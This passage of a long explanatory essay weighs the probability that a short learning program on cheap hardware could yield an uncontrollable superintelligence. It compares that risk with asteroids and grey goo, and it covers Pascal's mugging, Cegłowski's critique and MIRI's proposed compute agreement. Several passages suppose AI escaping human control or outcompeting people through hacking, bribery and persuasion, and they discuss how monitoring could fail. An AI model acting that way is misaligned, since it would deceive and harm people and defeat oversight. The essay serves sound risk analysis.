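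Both columns start high because it is easy to accept that a short program exists when running time doesn't matter. At step 2, the sceptic points out that the transformer's advantage appeared only in large training runs, while the sympathiser relies on the brain's low energy use and Byrnes's estimate. The sceptic's 10% for step 3 reflects 70 years of unsuccessful search, but the sympathiser expects AI systems to help with the search over the next 30 years.

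The sceptic expects the program to run short of data or experiments at step 4. At step 5, they expect that other powerful AI systems will already exist and people will have learned to monitor them. The sympathiser replies that anyone could copy a program that runs on cheap hardware, so people would have to contain every copy.

The results differ by a factor of about 800. Step 2 contributes a factor of 12, compared with 5 for step 3, 4 for step 5 and 3 for step 4. With these inputs, better evidence about the hardware would do the most to narrow the gap between the two people's estimates. Allowing the largest data centres would make step 2 much more likely but step 5 less likely, because few organisations could run the program and many people would notice them doing it.

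Someone who thinks the sceptic is probably right should still have a higher estimate than the sceptic's. Giving the sceptical column a weight of 90% and the sympathetic one 10% produces about 0.7%, nearly all of it from the sympathetic column.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, objects to the idea of a "probability of doom" because, he says, the outcome depends on choices people can still make. He became frustrated when people at AI companies used the phrase as if their decisions made no difference. His objection applies mainly to steps 3 and 5, which depend on who looks for the program and how carefully they test it. Steps 1 and 2 concern whether a fast, short program exists, which is a fact about computation that nobody's choices can change.

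### Dependent steps and other routes

It is easy to get a chain like this wrong by treating the steps as independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that powerful learning is cheap and easy. If it is, steps 2 to 5 each have a 90% chance of holding. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers any one of these steps alone will correctly give it

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 26\%.$$

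Multiplying four of these figures gives 0.5%. But the chance that all four steps hold is

$$0.2 \times 0.9^4 + 0.8 \times 0.1^4 \approx 13\%,$$

which is nearly 30 times higher. The steps tend to succeed together because they share a cause.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the final estimate. If the program is easy to find, several groups may find early, clumsy versions at about the same time, and people will have more warning. So a higher chance at step 3 could mean a lower chance at step 5.

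Splitting the argument into more steps can also make almost anything look unlikely, because people rarely give a step a probability above 80% or 90%. Five steps at 80% each give a result of 33%. If someone splits each step in two and gives every new step 80%, the result drops to 11%, even though the underlying facts are the same.

The sceptical column's figure of 1 in 11,000 covers only one route to catastrophe, so concluding from it that AI is safe would be the opposite mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that no universal sequence leads from capability to catastrophe. It treats extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment as separate outcomes that all have to be counted. The possible causes it lists include harmful use by people, competition between developers and growing dependence on AI, none of which requires a compact program.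 If these other routes had a combined chance of 5%, removing the compact-program route would change the total by less than 0.01 percentage points.

This also limits what anyone can infer from the surveys. The sympathetic column's 7% for one route is higher than the 2023 median of 5% for AI catastrophe by any route, so no one can consistently accept both. The 7% is compatible with the newer median of 10%, but only if about 70% of the danger comes from a compact program on cheap hardware, and few AI researchers have said anything like that.

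### The four risks side by side

| | Core algorithm | Asteroid | Grey goo | Simulation-hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cases | None, though short training programs have produced broadly capable models | Many, including about 200 confirmed craters | None, though bacteria copy themselves in the wild | None |
| Known mechanism | Partly: learning from data works, but growth to superintelligence is unproven | Yes | In outline, with no working machine | No |
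| Known physical limits | On hardware and energy, but not on ability | Yes, from size and speed | Yes, from materials, energy and waste heat | None that must apply to the host |
| Likely warning | Perhaps unusually fast gains in small tests | Decades for catalogued asteroids, much less for some comets | Months to minutes, depending on the design | None |
| Evidence that could change the estimate | How new learners improve with scale; a correct theory of the cortex; a broad search that fails | New observations of orbits | A working replicator and its measured waste heat | Signs of a simulation, which would reveal little about its end |
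| Available precautions | Tests on limited hardware without internet access | Surveys and deflection | Machines that depend on supplied parts and power; monitoring | Not building ancestor simulations, with unknown benefit |

Of the four risks, only the asteroid impact has a probability based mainly on observations. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid at least 1 km wide will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 140,000. The sceptical chain gives a higher probability, even though it covers only 30 years. But if the sceptic lowered step 2 from 5% to 0.4%, the two risks would be about equal, and no experiment so far can distinguish between those two values.

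The core algorithm falls between grey goo and simulation-hacking, because researchers can experiment on learning algorithms today but know of no physical limit on how capable these algorithms can become.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could, without alarming anyone, follow simple instructions to build a device that destroys the world. The question covers both the core algorithm and grey goo. He calls such instructions a *recipe for ruin*, which *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) defines as a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or perhaps kill more than 90% of people. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that such technologies exist. Nobody knows of one yet.

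Nielsen uses Ice-9, a fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, to illustrate how something could destroy the world without the enormous energy of an asteroid impact. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature, and any liquid water that touches it turns into more Ice-9, so a single crystal would freeze the oceans. It needs little energy of its own because it only rearranges water already there.

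For both a core algorithm and grey goo, the difficult part is finding a pattern. Once someone has it, only ordinary materials are needed: living matter for the replicator, computers and text for the program. An asteroid is different because nobody can make one from a list of instructions. A simulation hack might work from such a list, but no one knows what even the first instruction would be.

A common reply to Ice-9 is that if it were possible, it would already have formed by chance. The oceans contain about $5 \times 10^{46}$ water molecules. If each had taken part in a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years, they would have produced roughly $6 \times 10^{75}$ arrangements. That is enough to find a particular pattern of about 250 bits, but a pattern of 300 bits would almost certainly never have appeared. Nielsen therefore finds the reply reassuring about Ice-9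 forming by accident, but not about someone designing it, because a pattern could be simple enough for a person to write down and still be far too complicated for chance to produce.

Natural selection can produce patterns that chance can't. Nielsen's example is the microbes that evolved a new form of photosynthesis about 2.4 billion years ago. They filled the air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life that existed then, and he suggests that this may have been the first victory of a grey goo on Earth. Evolution also produced human intelligence, a powerful general learner. Neither the microbes nor humans have ended all life, but this doesn't show that engineered replicators or learners would be as slow or as limited.

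Nielsen lists four hopes for avoiding disaster if superintelligence arrives:

1. Recipes for ruin don't exist.
2. If they do exist, a superintelligence can't find them.
3. If it finds them, its safeguards stop people from learning them.
4. If people learn them, nobody is both willing and able to use them.

He strongly doubts all four hopes. This is another chain, because disaster requires every hope to fail. If each had an even chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the chance that all four fail would be 1 in 16. A core algorithm might itself be a recipe for ruin, if the program it grows into escapes control. Or it might put a superintelligence in the hands of many people, some of whom would ask it for other recipes.

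Sometimes an ingredient is harder to get than the instructions. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and his published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Grey goo would not face this limit once the first machine worked, because it would feed on plants and animals. The scarce ingredient for a core algorithm would be computing power. If the program needs a large data centre, governments could watch the few places able to run it, but Byrnes thinks the gaming cards already sold in shops might be enough.

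## Whether "you cannot prove it is impossible" justifies concern

A missing proof doesn't tell anyone how likely it is that a short program could turn a gaming computer into a superintelligence. Nobody can prove that such a program is impossible, which some people treat as a reason for alarm, and nobody has proved that one exists, which others treat as a reason to ignore the subject.

### Possibility and probability

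An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Travelling faster than light is logically possible but, as far as physicists know, not physically possible. A physically possible event can still be far too unlikely to worry about. For example, the air molecules in a room could all drift into the left half and suffocate anyone on the right. For just 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all on the left at a given moment is $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. A room holds vastly more molecules, so the chance is far smaller.

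Whether a probability is worth acting on depends on what is at stake and what acting would require. A 1% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth was enough for astronomers to warn the United Nations, although the same chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic.

Hutter's AIXI*tl* shows that a compact core is logically possible, and the human brain shows that a general learner is physically possible. Neither shows how likely it is that someone will find a short program that does as much on cheap hardware.

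We can't get that probability from the lack of a disproof either. Suppose a thousand people each predict the day when someone will first complete a core algorithm, and each picks a different one of the next thousand days. Nobody can prove any of them wrong today. But at most one can be right, so the probabilities of their predictions can't add up to more than 100%, or average more than 0.1%. If we gave every claim that nobody can disprove at least a 1% chance, these predictions would add up to at least 1,000%.

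Demanding proof of danger before taking any interest is also a mistake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. He later testified that managers had expected the engineers to prove the launch was unsafe, which they couldn't do with the little data they had. The paper's title refers to the principle that a large enough possible disaster deserves attention even if its probability is low. The probabilities in such decisions are often imprecise and disputed, but people still have to use them, even if they choose to do nothing.

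The only complete proof that a core algorithm is dangerous might be the disaster itself. Legg's theorem on unprovable predictors also means that a very powerful program could work even if no one could prove how powerful it was.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

A better reason to take an apparently tiny risk seriously comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might not be. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. Then

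$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

This total is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, making the first term zero, the total would still be one in a million.

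One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws in about 11% of the statistical results, though many were rounding and copying errors that needn't change a conclusion.

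A calculation can be wrong because someone made an arithmetic mistake, applied a correct theory to a model that leaves out something important, or relied on a theory that is wrong or incomplete. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

An error in the report could mean that the true risk is much higher than its figure of one in a billion, but only very slightly lower. If the figure were 50%, an error could just as easily go in either direction. Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning could be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the report at face value, the combined estimate would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

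However, we can't get $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ from the formula. A mistake in an argument for safety removes a reason for confidence, but it isn't a reason to expect disaster. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion even when the argument fails, the total stays at one in a billion.

### The atmosphere and the particle colliders

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski describes the problem in the text of his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and release energy. If that energy made more nitrogen fuse, the reaction could spread through the air. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski thinks their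 confidence was justified because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood.

Nine years later, designers at the same laboratory expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the theory, but they left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. A good theory therefore isn't enough to make a calculation safe, and a similar omission in 1945 could have been far worse.

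Ord and colleagues apply their formula to two particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars.

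That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the stated risk.

The original argument did contain a gap. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected the problem with evidence about when planets form, and their new upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion held up.

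A 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was harder to undermine because it had backup arguments. The worry was that the machine might create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. The reviewers argued that:

1. Several physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth long ago.
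3. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the true figure would be higher, but relying on three is still much safer than relying on one.

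Ord and colleagues weren't satisfied with the review. Suppose society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. Even if the review had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given that flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought no one had justified a figure that low. But no one had justified a higher figure either, and even if the review were flawed, disaster would still require stable black holes that behave unlike anything physicists expect.

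The formula is most useful for checking extremely small probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole review, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Such a figure can describe only the formula's first term. If there is a one in a trillion chance that the argument fails and disaster follows, the total probability is at least $10^{28}$ times as large as $10^{-40}$.

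### Arguments against a core algorithm

The main arguments against a core algorithm are more likely to fail in how they apply to the world than in their mathematics. The no-free-lunch theorem, for example, is sound but doesn't describe the problems people actually face.

The previous section's invented sceptic gave the catastrophe a 1 in 11,000 chance. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the sceptic's reasoning has a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1%, the total is

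$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{11{,}000} + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx \frac{1}{1{,}700}.$$

If the chance in that case is 0.1%, the total is only about 1 in 7,300. The answer depends mostly on this chance, and neither side has good evidence for its value.

The asteroid estimate is much less sensitive to this kind of doubt. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the telescope surveys give no useful information. We would still estimate from the crater record that the chance of a large impact in the next century is about 1 in 7,000. Including the possible error therefore raises the total from 1 in 140,000 to only about 1 in 120,000. If the sceptic is wrong about a core algorithm, we have no similar record to limit our estimate of the risk.

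Arguments for danger can fail too. An argument might imply a 90% chance of catastrophe. If it has a 30% chance of being sound, and the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 1%, the total chance of catastrophe is about 28%. So a person who uses the formula to raise low estimates should also use it to lower high ones.

### Pascal's mugging

Small probabilities cause more trouble when someone multiplies them by enormous stakes. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story of a robber who has forgotten his gun and has to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. In the story, Pascal always chooses the option with the highest expected value and thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good.

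The robber claims to have magical powers. Pascal admits a 1 in 10 quadrillion ($10^{-16}$) chance that the robber has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day. The robber promises 1,000 quadrillion ($10^{18}$) happy days in return, so the expected reward is

$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} = 100 \text{ days}.$$

Pascal can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. Every number in the story is finite, so he can't avoid the conclusion by rejecting infinite values, as he could with his own wager about God.

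Pascal could resist the robber's offer by trusting him less the more he promises. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that Pascal earlier says he would be much less likely to believe a promise of 20,000 livres than one of 100, and the robber doesn't object. If belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never makes the deal better. Pascal gives up this defence when he assigns a single probability to the robber keeping his promise, whatever its size.

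Another reply is that there are equal and opposite possibilities. A different stranger might reward Pascal just as generously for keeping his wallet, and Pascal has no more reason to believe one story than the other. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why their formula doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but no plausible mechanism connects the two. Not dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel out.

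Opposing possibilities stop cancelling out when someone identifies a mechanism that favours one side. For example, an unfamiliar learning program can do more harm with internet access than on an isolated computer. It is harder to say whether further research on such programs would raise or lower the risk, since the same result could help one person control a powerful learner and another build one.

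### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks Pascal's mistake is taking a rough estimate literally. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he argues that people should combine such estimates with what they already know. For example, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5.

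Suppose experience suggests that the value of your actions is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action has a value of $X$, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of $s$. If both follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

$$\frac{X}{1+s^2}.$$

With $X = 10$ and a fairly reliable estimate, $s = 1$, the action is worth 5. But the mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the stated one. Karnofsky represents this by setting $s$ equal to $X$, which gives

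$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}.$$

A claimed value of 10 is now worth about 0.1, and a claimed value of 1,000 about 0.001, so bigger promises are less attractive, as they are for Baumann.

This is a good reason to distrust a charity that multiplies a guess by the number of people who might ever live. It also explains why gathering evidence is valuable, since a smaller $s$ can greatly raise the final estimate. But the exact result relies on bell curves, which give extreme outcomes almost no probability. A few actions, such as eradicating smallpox, have had effects far outside most people's experience. If extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve implies, using the formula means rejecting some real opportunities along with the mugger's offer.

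### The dispute over tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a certain threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such a man doesn't worry about it. Bradley Monton defended a version of this approach in 2019, arguing that a rational person can treat a small enough probability as zero and that people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

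Buffon's threshold would let people ignore both the sceptic's 1 in 11,000 for a core algorithm and the 1 in 140,000 for undiscovered asteroids. Yet governments pay for asteroid surveys, which seems sensible. Small risks also add up. Someone who took 10,000 separate gambles, each with a 1 in 11,000 chance of disaster, would have about a 60% chance of at least one disaster. A far lower threshold could rule out the mugger's threat without ruling out any of these risks, but it would need some justification beyond giving the right answer in the mugger's case.

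Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that tiny probabilities should dominate a decision if the stakes are high enough, a position philosophers call fanaticism. In one of his arguments, you would always accept a 1% smaller chance of success in return for saving enough extra lives if you succeed. If you start with a certainty of saving one life and make 2,300 such trades, your chance of saving anyone falls to about 1 in 10 billion. If each trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves you with a better option than you started with, you should prefer the final gamble to saving one life for certain.

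To avoid this conclusion, you have to say that at some point no number of extra lives could make up for a 1% smaller chance of saving them, or that a series of improvements can leave you worse off. Both claims are hard to accept, but so is letting people die for a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) looks for a principled line between ordinary decisions and extreme ones. It discusses a calculation by Bostrom that assigns a 1% chance to a future with $10^{52}$ happy lives. On those figures, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point is worth $10^{39}$ lives on average, which would outweigh anything anyone could do for the people alive today.

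The paper's alternative relies on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Neither saving one life for certain nor taking a tiny chance of saving a trillion dominates the other, so the rule alone permits either. Adding uncertainty about how much good or bad the world will contain regardless of the choice can make the option with the higher expected value dominate in everyday cases, while often leaving people free to refuse extreme gambles.

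The problem can arise without any claim to magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and argues from plausible claims about humanity's long-term future. That future might be enormous, and any everyday action has a tiny chance of affecting it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is fair when there are reasons for those probabilities. Even the invented sceptic's estimate is about a trillion times as high as the one Pascal gave the robber. But one person may have only a tiny effect on the risk. A donation that reduced the sceptic's risk by one part in a billion would change the probability of catastrophe by only about $10^{-13}$. A government that could remove a tenth of the risk wouldn't face this problem.

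### Cegłowski on modest premises

Cegłowski told the story of the burning atmosphere to introduce an attack on Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence. He lists six modest-looking premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary physical object.
3. Minds far smarter than ours are possible.
4. Computers can become much faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of a computer.
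6. It would repeatedly improve itself.

Anyone who accepts all six premises seems committed to expecting a disaster. Cegłowski's best point is that the last two are much less modest than they look. The first four establish only that a superintelligence is physically possible, while the last two add the speed and danger. He says nobody can become a better surgeon by operating on the part of their brain that does surgery, and an AI's abilities may be just as entangled. A new mind might also need years of experience with people and the world. He observed that AI was succeeding because researchers were training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, not because programs were rewriting themselves.

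He also recommends judging such ideas from the outside. If people in strange robes gave you a seemingly unanswerable argument that a UFO was coming, you should still suspect a cult. In his words, "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism." He feared that this kind of thinking distracted programmers from present harms such as surveillance.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that software can do things that brains can't. A program that finds a faster way to run its calculations can install the change and restart, or copy itself. It can also pool experience. By MIRI's estimate, a year of records from Britain's National Health Service would contain about as much experience as one doctor could gain in 50,000 years. On the UFO comparison, the response argues that most people who thought they could fly were wrong, but so was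 anyone who dismissed the Wright brothers for that reason. MIRI thinks the only reliable way to judge is to examine the engineering.

That is reasonable advice for someone who can judge the engineering. Someone who can't has more reason to rely on Cegłowski's outside view, because a clever argument may contain a flaw they would miss. But the outside view only justifies lowering a probability, not setting it to zero.

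Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* gives a different reply, arguing that AI could be dangerous without improving itself. A system with human abilities that thought 100 times faster, remembered everything and planned well might outcompete people through ordinary hacking, bribery and persuasion. This weakens Cegłowski's case against worrying about AI in general. It gives less support to the core-algorithm scenario, because a compact program would still have to acquire those abilities.

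### Research, monitoring and restrictions

MIRI also argues that starting work early wastes little if AI turns out to be easy to control, and helps a lot if it turns out to be hard. This is a good argument for inexpensive measures, such as testing new learning algorithms on isolated machines. Funders can pay a few people to follow research on the cortex, and governments can set up a confidential way for researchers to report a dangerous discovery instead of publishing it.

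A rough calculation suggests that such measures could be worth the money even to a sceptic. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, a 1 in 11,000 chance of it amounts to about 730,000 expected deaths. A 10-million-dollar program that removed 1% of the risk would prevent about 7,300 of them, at roughly 1,400 dollars each. But the 1% is invented, and Karnofsky warns against taking such guesses literally. If the program removed only 0.001% of the risk, preventing each death would cost about 1.4 million dollars.

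Restrictions are harder to justify in this way, because the usual proposals limit large computing centres and wouldn't stop a program that needs only one gaming card.

The most detailed proposal to deal with this problem comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at MIRI. They propose that the United States and China lead an agreement that would:

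- prohibit any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP;
- allow more than 16 H100 data-centre chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored buildings;
- restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train.

Byrnes's estimates imply that training a brain-like AI would take between $6 \times 10^{20}$ and $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Developers would need permission at the high end of this range but not at the low end, and even when they needed it, an inspector would have no obvious way to find one gaming card. Sixteen H100s, which the agreement would let people keep without monitoring, could perform $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week at full speed.

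Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly for this reason. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that needs $10^{24}$ FLOP today would need $10^{22}$ in a little over four years. Eventually, ordinary computers would become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also accept that their limits on computing would fail if a new kind of AI needed far less of it, so they would let the agreement's technical body extend the research restrictions to brain-inspired AI and the mapping of brain connections.

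To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that this seems feasible. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they concede that work on a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with commonly available hardware. The proposal would therefore be least effective in the scenario that worries people who believe in a compact core.

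They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, harming industry and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" and say that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. They still consider the alternative worse because they think a superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape human control. Someone who doesn't share that view would see much less benefit in the agreement, with the same drawbacks.

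Advocates of controlling research point to precedents. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to perform certain experiments with DNA. But a nuclear bomb also needs scarce material, which a short program would not. The biologists also largely agreed on which experiments were dangerous, and there is no such agreement about research that might lead to a program nobody has found.

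A ban would also stop some of the research that could show whether the danger is real. For example, it might prohibit tests of how a new learning algorithm improves with scale. Prohibiting these tests would be reasonable if they were likely to produce the dangerous program, but not if they would show that the approach doesn't work.

### Four questions to ask

Instead of asking whether anyone has proved a catastrophe impossible, people can ask four questions about a proposed precaution:

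1. Is there evidence for a mechanism that could cause the harm, and a reason to think the precaution would interrupt it?
2. Can people learn more before they have to decide?
3. What would acting cost, including any useful knowledge it would prevent?
4. What could go wrong while people wait, and could they reverse it?

| | Asteroid surveys | Isolated tests of new learners | A ban on general AI research | A ban on cosmic-ray tests for a simulation |
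|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Observed | Partly understood | Partly understood, but hard to interrupt on cheap hardware | None known |
| Learning more | The surveys provide the evidence | The tests provide the evidence | Harder under a ban | Unlikely to reveal what causes a shutdown |
| Cost of acting | Low | Low | Very high | Lost physics |
| Cost of waiting | Less time to deflect an asteroid | Someone may release a program before anyone studies it | Possibly irreversible | Unknown |

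If a precaution fails the first question, we can reject it without asking the other three, because it is as likely to cause the harm as to prevent it. The pencil example fails this way, and so does the cosmic-ray ban. Asteroid surveys and isolated tests do well on all four questions. The research ban has a possible mechanism, but it is expensive and might fail if one card is enough, so it needs stronger evidence than the tests do.

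New evidence could change these answers. For example, if a new learning algorithm trained on one gaming graphics card matched language models that had used a thousand times as much computing, and its results were still improving quickly, the laboratory would have good reason to keep the code private and tell a government before training a larger version. It would have to decide on this rule before running the test, because a short program can't be withdrawn once someone posts it online.
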